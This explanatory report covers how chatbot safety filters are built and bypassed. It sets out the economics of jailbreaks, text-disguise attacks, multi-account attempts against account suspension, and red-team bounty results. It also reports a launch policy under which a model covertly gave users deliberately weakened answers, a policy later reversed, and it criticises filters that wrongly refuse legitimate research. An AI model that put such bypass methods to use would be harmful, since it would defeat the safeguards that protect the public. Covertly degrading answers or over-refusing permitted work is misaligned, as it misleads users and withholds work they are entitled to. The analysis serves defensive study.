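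### What is proved and what is only likely

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A filter that receives only the text can't apply a policy that depends on who sent it | Proved |
| For some models, no external filter that is much faster than the model can work | Proved, if time-lock puzzles exist |
| No filter can correctly judge what every program will do | Proved for unlimited memory; possible on real computers, but sometimes impossibly slow |
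| No useful filter can make one of today's chatbots impossible to bypass | Conjectured |
| The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested | Observed |

The conjecture matters most to operators, and Anthropic believes it. On 12 June 2026 it wrote that perfect resistance to bypasses was probably "not currently possible for any model provider" and that people would probably find universal bypasses eventually. On 30 June it went further, writing that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust". Neither statement cites a theorem. Anthropic had a reason to lower expectations, because the government had just restricted its model over a bypass, but it says it made the same point when it released Fable 5.

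Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs Gray Swan AI, takes a similar view. He says in The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". His company sells AI security, so he isn't neutral either. The UK AI Security Institute's results are better evidence because the institute tests systems from many developers and has nothing to sell. Still, those results can't show that the next system will have a vulnerability, and FAR.AI's failure to find a reliable bypass of Fable 5 doesn't show that none exists.

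### What a bypass costs

Even if every useful filter has a bypass, finding it may take more effort than it is worth. Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to find one, and he told NIST that defenders should aim to put new exploits beyond "attackers' resources". Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they resist someone with tools.

If each attempt costs c and has an independent probability p of success, the average cost of finding a bypass is:

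average cost = c / p

Suppose each attempt takes £2 worth of someone's time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A bypass would cost £2,000 on average, which few customers would pay for a chatbot's opinion on funds. If the bank improved the filter until only 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the average cost would rise to £20,000. People could still bypass the filter, but almost nobody would have a reason to try. However, a criminal gang that expected to make £1 million from a cyberattack would consider either cost small.

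Unlike a burglar, who has to start again on each new safe, people can copy a bypass that someone else has found. If 1,000 people split the cost of the £2,000 bypass, each would pay £2. A filter's protection therefore also depends on how much one bypass unlocks and how quickly the developer fixes it. Anthropic says it aims to make any bypass of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce. It also compares bypasses to flaws in ordinary software, which every program has, but concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix.

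## What makes a filter harder to bypass, and at what cost?

Developers can make filters harder to bypass, but the defences have drawbacks. A stricter filter blocks more harmless questions, a larger one needs more computing power, and one that waits for the chatbot to finish its answer delays every reply. Two papers on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers measure both the protection and most of these drawbacks.

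### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a written policy, which they call a constitution. Their chemistry policy bans help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, but allows explanations of school chemistry and household products. They consider the list of allowed content essential for avoiding needless refusals.

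A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category in the policy, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rewording them, and a language model adds imitations of known attacks. To ban something new, the developers edit the policy and generate new examples instead of collecting and labeling real messages.

One classifier checks the question, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading without waiting for the complete answer, but a single false alarm can cut off a harmless one. To reduce this risk, later in training the software measures the classifier's error by its highest score so far in each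 answer, not just its latest one.

The paper reports results for two versions of the system. People attacked an early prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, competing for payments of up to $15,000. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine answered more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a usable product.

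The improved version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to less than 5%, but these attacks were prepared in advance and didn't adapt to each refusal. People spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the earlier version, which was too strict to use, but they hadn't attacked the more practical version in the same way.

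### The 2026 successor

Checking the question and the answer separately can miss a banned subject that is obvious when the two are read together. Suppose a customer lists three funds and asks the bank's assistant which one to buy. The reply "The second one" is recognizable as investment advice only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers had exploited this gap in the older design. Their new design checks the answer together with the question as the answer is being generated.

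This uses more computing, so the system runs a lighter check first. In one version, a classifier that uses about a third as much computing as the main one reads everything and passes on about 10%. Together, the two use about 43% of the computing needed to send everything to the main classifier (1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43). The final version replaces the first classifier with a detector on the model's activations, which uses almost no computing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

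The table shows how each version did. A bypass counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing, compared with the older design | Serious bypasses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
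| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation detector first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most convincing result. If the older design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a chatbot, as in the 2025 paper, the newest would add less than 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few serious bypasses of any version. If the oldest and newest designs were equally easy to bypass, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the newest design's favour about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal bypass of the newest design in about 1,736 hours. But the bounty for the version with the low-compute classifier had also produced no universal bypasses, and experts working outside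 that bounty later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Compared with the researchers' own copy of the older design, the new design cut refusals of real traffic by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. The paper compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the drop look larger. The newest design also refuses more than the two intermediate ones, and the activation detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

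A filter can also make a successful bypass less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a graduate-level science test while applying two attacks that disguise the text. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who has to disguise everything may therefore get a much less competent assistant, though the results suggest that some disguises reduce its competence far less than others.

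These refusal rates don't apply to Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers extend the same line of work to much broader policies. Its safeguards triggered in up to 5% of sessions. A narrow policy on weapons can affect few people because hardly anyone asks about the banned subject, but a policy that covers most of biology affects many more, however well the classifier works.

### Training for consistent verdicts

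Rewording a message shouldn't change a filter's verdict if the meaning stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested this on six publicly available guard models by rewording the chatbot's answers. In one example, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, low enough to flag it.

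To fix this, the researchers had a language model reword each answer several times and discard any version that changed the meaning. The guard model scored the remaining versions, and training software chose one target score for the whole group. It then adjusted the guard model to reduce the average distance from that target:

error = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the safety scores of the n versions, and t is the target. The method needs no human labels, but its accuracy depends on the target. Suppose five versions of an insulting answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. Their average is 0.49, so training towards it would make the guard model treat the insult as almost acceptable. When a few scores are unusually high, Pinneri and Louizos instead use a low target such as the 25th percentile, which is 0.25 here. Training towards simple averages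 made the models more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed them towards calling everything safe.

The table gives their results for the three larger models. An answer counts as a flip if at least one rewording changes the verdict.

| Guard model | Average flip rate, before and after | Accuracy on a separate safety test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
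| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

The average flip rate gives equal weight to three groups of answers, those the model originally rated clearly safe, doubtful and clearly unsafe, so it differs from the share of all answers that flipped. Fewer than 1% of the clearly safe answers flipped even before training. Among the clearly unsafe answers, which matter most for evasion, the larger models' flip rate fell from about 50% to 10% after training. Some of the rates before training were exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that this group contained few answers.

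The training doesn't make the filter more expensive to run, but it can cause new false positives. The researchers tested the models on answers rewritten in styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After the training, Llama Guard's verdict flipped on 37% of clearly unsafe answers, down from 58%, but on 10% of clearly safe ones, up from 6.5%. Granite Guardian's verdict flipped on 27% of clearly safe answers, up from 19%.

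In this study, Pinneri and Louizos used a collection of prompts about toxic language and reworded answers rather than users' questions. Nobody was trying to get past the filter. The method should also reduce accidental misses on a bank's banned topics, but an attacker would look for a rewording that the filter still misses.

### Choosing a safety margin

If a filter produces scores, an operator can make it harder to bypass by lowering its threshold. This is how a laboratory adds a safety margin without retraining anything. Suppose a filter receives 100 dangerous questions about biology and 10,000 harmless ones. The dangerous ones score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The table gives illustrative figures for the case where each group's scores follow a bell curve and the two averages are three standard deviations apart.

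| Threshold | Dangerous questions caught, out of 100 | Harmless questions blocked, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 46 | 10 |
| High | 75 | 100 |
| Medium | 91 | 500 |
| Low | 96 | 1,000 |
| Very low | 99 | 3,000 |

Recall and false positives rise together, but at different rates. Moving from the first row to the second catches 29 more dangerous questions and blocks 90 more harmless ones, or about three harmless questions for each dangerous one. Moving from "low" to "very low" catches only three more dangerous questions and blocks another 2,000 harmless ones, or more than 600 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm answering those three questions could cause.

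A better classifier would change the whole table. If retraining moved the two averages four standard deviations apart, the filter could catch 95 dangerous questions instead of 75 while still blocking 100 harmless ones. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter partly aimed to do this. Anthropic illustrates the update as a boundary that moved closer to the dual-use questions because the classifier had become better at recognising them.

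An operator can also reduce false positives by banning less. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of Fable 5's successor, claims that its cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. It later describes the same change as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the reduction comes from a new policy that lets users search for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Some requests that the old filter correctly blocked are now allowed, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the filter became.

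### Adding layers

Operators often use several safeguards in sequence, hoping each will catch what the others miss. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of banned messages and an output filter misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 2% of banned messages (0.10 × 0.20) get past both. But if every message that gets past the input filter also gets past the output filter, the second filter adds no protection and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

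The false positives remain in either case. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless conversations and either one can block, together they wrongly block up to 2%. Adding the second filter could therefore double the number of wrongly blocked users without stopping any more banned messages.

The result usually lies between these extremes. OpenAI's checks on prompts and outputs, for example, together missed more than independent checks would have. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of attacks from their human testing. With trained refusals alone, 14% succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so the output check stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers. But only 16% of the attacks worked even on a model with no safety training, because testers had changed the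 questions so much to avoid the classifiers.

Layers help more if they work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared how three detectors ranked the same attacks. The activation detector agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers of different sizes agreed with each other. Their final system therefore combines the first two by taking a weighted average of their raw scores:

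final score = 0.55 × detector score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the detector gives a suspicious message 2.0 and the classifier gives it −1.0, their weighted sum is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. With a threshold of 0, the system blocks the message, even though the classifier alone would have passed it. If the detector gives only 0.5, the sum is −0.175 and the message gets through. In an earlier test of such combinations, the researchers set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. The combination stopped more attacks than either the detector or the classifier alone, so the gain didn't come from a higher refusal rate.

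### Defences around the filter

Filters are easier to defend when other safeguards limit what an attacker can do. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, trained refusals reduced the specialists' success rate only from 16% to 14%. Refusals probably matter more against someone who asks a harmful question directly.

Suspending accounts limits the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the company suspends an account after ten blocked messages. An attacker with one account has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of succeeding before the suspension. Ten accounts allow 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 63%, and Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models' abilities have used thousands of fake accounts. The rule would also harm honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, a biologist who asks 1,000 harmless questions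 would have about 20 blocked, which is twice the limit.

Reviewing stored conversations can reveal patterns that no single message contains, but it reduces privacy. To limit this, Anthropic plans to let business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, where automated checks still run but the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but it could work badly if the people misusing the model also review the alerts.

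Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, are fairly cheap. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in rewards, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing. Their bounty also revealed a fault outside the classifiers, which testing the output classifier separately would have missed. One tester appeared to have found a universal bypass, but the system had been sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

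A bounty in which testers find nothing is only moderately reassuring. Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal bypass, but *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief initial test. Sharma and colleagues also point out that their testers were paid once they got answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

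Retraining a filter quickly reduces how long each bypass works. Anthropic can add a newly discovered attack to its synthetic examples and train a new classifier, as it did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. That classifier blocked more harmless requests, and other rushed repairs are likely to do the same, because learning which similar requests are harmless takes longer.

### Verified access

Most of these defences improve protection but block more legitimate users or require more spending on computing. Verified access reduces the number of legitimate users blocked by giving the operator information that isn't in the message. If a hospital has confirmed a nurse's identity, the system can answer her question about a dangerous dose and still refuse a poisoner who asks the same thing.

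Anthropic offered approved organisations Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, alongside Fable 5. It can also lift restrictions individually. Its first plan for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry filter but keep the cybersecurity filter.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides access for security work into three tiers. According to Help Net Security, Defense Access is for people who protect systems they own or maintain, and for some individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within a few days. Red Team Access, for authorised test attacks, excludes individuals and can take a few weeks to get. It still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware. Specialized Access, for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar targets, has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic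 reviews each applicant with the US government.

A very strict filter could prevent a lot of defensive work. Anthropic reports that partners with access to Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, and it considers this an undercount. Not all of these discoveries depended on relaxed filters, since weaker models can also find some flaws, but the figure gives an idea of the possible loss.

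Biologists have had to wait longer for access. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, the programme had enrolled its first participants, and the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Life scientists can now apply for the current model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. OpenAI considers factors such as an institution's biosafety and security controls before giving it access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. For cybersecurity, it planned in September 2026 to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme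 called Daybreak.

Verified access works best for large organisations. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have an equally good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Verification also gives attackers a new target, because someone who steals an approved user's login, or works for an approved organisation, may not need to bypass the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the filter blocked none of the simulated cyber operations attempted with Red Team Access.

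### Filters as a condition of release

Anthropic treats strong filters as a requirement for releasing its most capable models to the public. When it first previewed the Mythos models, it said that wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

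Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections as models become more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues developed their classifiers as part of the company's commitments under this policy. According to Anthropic (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3, which included measures to stop the model from helping with a narrow range of dangerous tasks. The company's tests placed Mythos 5.1 below the policy's next risk tier, so the company kept the same safeguards as for Mythos 5.

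The condition is real, but it has no fixed pass mark. The announcements for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 don't state what recall the filters had to reach or how many hours they had to withstand expert attacks. Anthropic commissions some outside testing, but it decides for itself whether the safeguards are good enough. China's standard is easier to check because it sets percentages that a chatbot must reach, although a provider can choose easy questions.

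Some critics think Anthropic's filters are too strict. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers who learned that Fable 5 would send questions on some subjects to an older model. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that the company makes strong claims about biological risk without much public evidence. The biologist fears that governments will respond with harsh rules that hold back new treatments. If every new model had the filter that Fable 5 had at launch, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

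The August update addressed much of the complaint about health and coursework, but not the one about research. Anthropic has published some evidence of the risk. In one test, Mythos models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use this virus to deliver gene therapies, and Anthropic argues that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test shows that the models have a relevant skill, but doesn't measure how much closer it would bring someone to a weapon. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that there was also some scepticism about the company's later claim that people could have used its systems towards developing biological weapons.

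Anthropic has a commercial interest in biology too. It has built a laboratory and plans early-stage drug research. By the time outside biologists got a filtered version of Mythos 5, Anthropic's own protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of their work about tenfold. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to have a say in which scientists get access, though it doesn't show that the company made the filter strict to gain an advantage.

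The opposite objection is that a filter can make a company too willing to release a dangerous model. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known Windows vulnerability. If a company considers such a model safe to release mainly because of its filter, a serious bypass undermines that decision, and the company may have to withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

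## What happens after a message is flagged?

A flag has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. If the bank's filter flags a question about shares but the assistant answers anyway, the customer still gets the advice. Lawsuits over two sets of deaths concern much graver failures of this kind. In both cases, OpenAI's software had reportedly flagged a ChatGPT user months before people died.

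### Choosing a response

Operators can respond to a flag in at least eight ways, and they often combine several.

| Response | What it suits | What a false positive costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Log the message | Testing a filter, or finding patterns across many messages | The company keeps a record that wrongly links the user to a banned subject |
| Warn the user | Careless mistakes, such as pasting in a customer's details | A few seconds and some irritation |
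| Block the message or answer | Subjects the operator doesn't cover, or answers that are dangerous whoever asks | No answer |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Requests that are dangerous only with the strongest model's help | A worse answer, and sometimes an extra charge |
| Show crisis help | Signs that the user may be suicidal | An unneeded phone number, and perhaps the feeling of not being listened to |
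| Send to a human reviewer | Serious cases that depend on context | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Ban the account | Serious or repeated misuse | Loss of the service, possibly including saved work |
| Tell the authorities | A credible danger to someone's life | A police investigation |

Blocking works best when the answer itself would be dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon. It helps much less when the danger comes from the user's situation, because someone whose message about suicide gets no reply is still suicidal and has one fewer place to talk about it. Similarly, falling back to a weaker model limits what a user can learn about virology, but doesn't necessarily make the conversation any safer for a teenager in distress.

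Responses lower in the table generally burden the user more, so an operator should require more evidence before using them. One classifier can trigger several responses if each has its own threshold. Suppose a self-harm filter shows a helpline number above a score of 0.3 and sends the conversation to a reviewer above 0.8. A joke about dying of boredom that scores 0.4 would then bring up an unneeded phone number, but no reviewer would see the conversation. With a single threshold for both, the operator would have to either show the number too rarely or have reviewers read too many harmless conversations.

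### Fallback in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses fallback in its Opus models as well as in Fable 5. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes different rules for the two versions.

| Subject | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or testing a network by attacking it | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
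| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | No fallback, but safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Some work on building advanced language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

In the biology row, Opus 5 is allowed to answer because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to serious harm. Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 more capable than Opus 5 in biology, so it gave Opus 5.5 classifiers like Fable 5's. Opus 5.5 still answers everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

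The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results, material from connected services and the memory Claude keeps between conversations. A student who asks for a summary of a web page might get a weaker model because one paragraph on that page is about toxins, and would have trouble guessing why.

Claude displays a notice that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may not last, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged message then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

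As with Fable 5, developers have to enable fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the code that normally signals success, along with a stop reason. A program that checks only for errors could miss the refusal and show its user an empty reply.

A false positive can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for requests that its filters for biology, language-model development and reasoning extraction stop before Claude has written anything. Requests that the cybersecurity filter stops at that point are free. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the three filters that trigger it had the lowest false positive rates of its filters as of September 2026. The charge makes each bypass attempt slightly more expensive, but honest users whose questions are wrongly flagged also pay it.

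### A restriction that users couldn't see

Fable 5's fallback for biology and cybersecurity was visible from the start. But at launch, when users asked about building advanced AI models, the safeguards deliberately weakened the model's answers without telling them, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed this policy in one paragraph of the model's system card, a 319-page safety document.

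According to a paragraph that programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Instead, Anthropic could rewrite the request before the model processed it, or adjust the model's internal calculations or weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If 0.1% of organisations were affected and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would weaken 0.03 / 0.1 = 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, so the affected share of their answers would be smaller.

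False positives are much more harmful when the chatbot hides the restriction from the user. A researcher whose request is refused can ask someone else, but if she unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer, she may conclude that her idea doesn't work and abandon it, or build on a mistake. She also can't report an error she doesn't know about, so the developer learns less about how often its filter is wrong. The advantage of secrecy is that people trying to get past the filter can't tell which of their attempts triggered it.

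Critics included people who usually support AI safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI laboratories use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

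Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologised. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, arguing that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models and that the safeguards stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the United States in chips and software. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists the restricted subjects, such as designing AI chips and the systems that train large models.

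The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint about who may do frontier research. When the fallback is visible, outsiders can count how often the restriction applies. They need that count to judge whether the restriction is as narrow as Anthropic claims.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation software analysed every message and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 181 with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

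If these figures are right, caution about false positives can't fully explain the lack of intervention. Even a rule that ignored every score below 90% would have applied 23 times. A rule that sent an account to a reviewer after ten flags in one week would also have applied by April. The complaint doesn't establish how many other accounts would have met the second rule, so it's unclear whether reviewers could have kept up.

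The parents also allege that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although his earlier messages made its meaning clear. A filter that scores each item separately can miss the most urgent one. Counting earlier flags would reduce that danger, because the account would already be under review.

OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objects that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The family was still fighting the case in August 2026, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot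 protections after son's death*.

The flag counts and OpenAI's figure of more than 100 can both be accurate. If they are, ChatGPT kept giving the same kind of response as the danger grew, and nothing more serious followed. The parents argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, just as ChatGPT refuses requests for the text of copyrighted books. That might have helped, since they allege in their complaint that the chatbot encouraged him, but it could also have left him alone at a dangerous moment. Alerting a trained person would probably have been better.

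OpenAI has since added some steps of this kind. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's. If software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, but it doesn't let them read the conversations. A false alarm could still reveal something the teenager wanted to keep private. In April 2026 the company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive such alerts.

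### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the shooter's account, and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the shooter's name, the company discovered that the shooter had used a second account.

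The people suing OpenAI allege much more. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers considered the shooter a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), the mother of a wounded 12-year-old claims that 12 employees wanted to contact the authorities. No court had tested the families' claims when they announced their California lawsuits in April. The province filed its suit on 21 September, and OpenAI had not responded to it when Tom's Hardware published its article.

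The province also claims that a single call to the police could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, because it depends on what the police would have done over the following eight months. Outsiders can't yet judge OpenAI's decision because the conversations aren't public. OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, but British Columbia's attorney general says the company refused to disclose them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

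Even if OpenAI's account of events is accurate, the ban was a poor response to the danger. A ban makes sense for someone who is misusing the chatbot to do something they couldn't easily do otherwise, such as write malware. It does little to stop someone who may be planning violence, and it can leave the company knowing less about what that person does next.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria before the letter, and that it would report the same account today. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

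According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff examine a flagged conversation along with the user's other behaviour, then dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. At least in August 2025, the company didn't refer conversations about self-harm to the police, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

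### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't apply to the bank's assistant. How far it covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT is debatable.

Under the law, an operator may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many crisis referrals they issued. Someone injured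 by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Neither law requires a human to review the conversation or specifies what should happen if the user keeps returning in the same state, as reportedly happened in the Raine case. In August 2026, California's legislature was considering two more bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, that would add mandatory safeguards for children.

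These laws concern users who might harm themselves. Duties to report threats against others are less clear. Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required hosting services to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. Legislators designed that rule for services that store users' content, and it is unclear whether it applies to private conversations with a chatbot. In Canada, CIPPIC, an internet law clinic, argues that restricting who may use chatbots would not define what companies must do after they detect alarming behaviour. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's privacy policy let the company decide whether to share data with the authorities to protect the public.

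US law is much more definite about child sexual abuse material. Online services must report what they find to a national clearing house, though they don't have to search for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, partly because they assume nobody else will read the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers might pass threats against others to the police. Noor Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, reported that users were furious. Six months later, people were angry that the company hadn't reported a case to the police.

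The law professor Michael Geist opposes lowering the standard for police referrals. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he concedes that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better than only banning it. But he warns that a low standard would expose harmless users to police investigations. He also argues that the same reporting duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

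A looser standard for referring users to the police can add many harmless people for each dangerous one it identifies. Suppose ten users of a chatbot are planning violence. Under a strict standard, the company refers 100 accounts, including five of the ten. Under a looser one, it refers 5,000, including nine of the ten. The company has then referred four more dangerous people, but also 4,896 more harmless ones, or more than 1,200 for each dangerous person added. Some would be novelists or people describing violence they had suffered. Other users might stop confiding in chatbots, including people a chatbot could have directed to help.

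British Columbia rejects OpenAI's appeal to privacy, pointing out that OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, and that the company's own policy permitted disclosure. This is a good answer to any claim that OpenAI couldn't have made the disclosure. It doesn't settle how low the standard for disclosure should be for other users, because reviewers have to decide without knowing which users will act.

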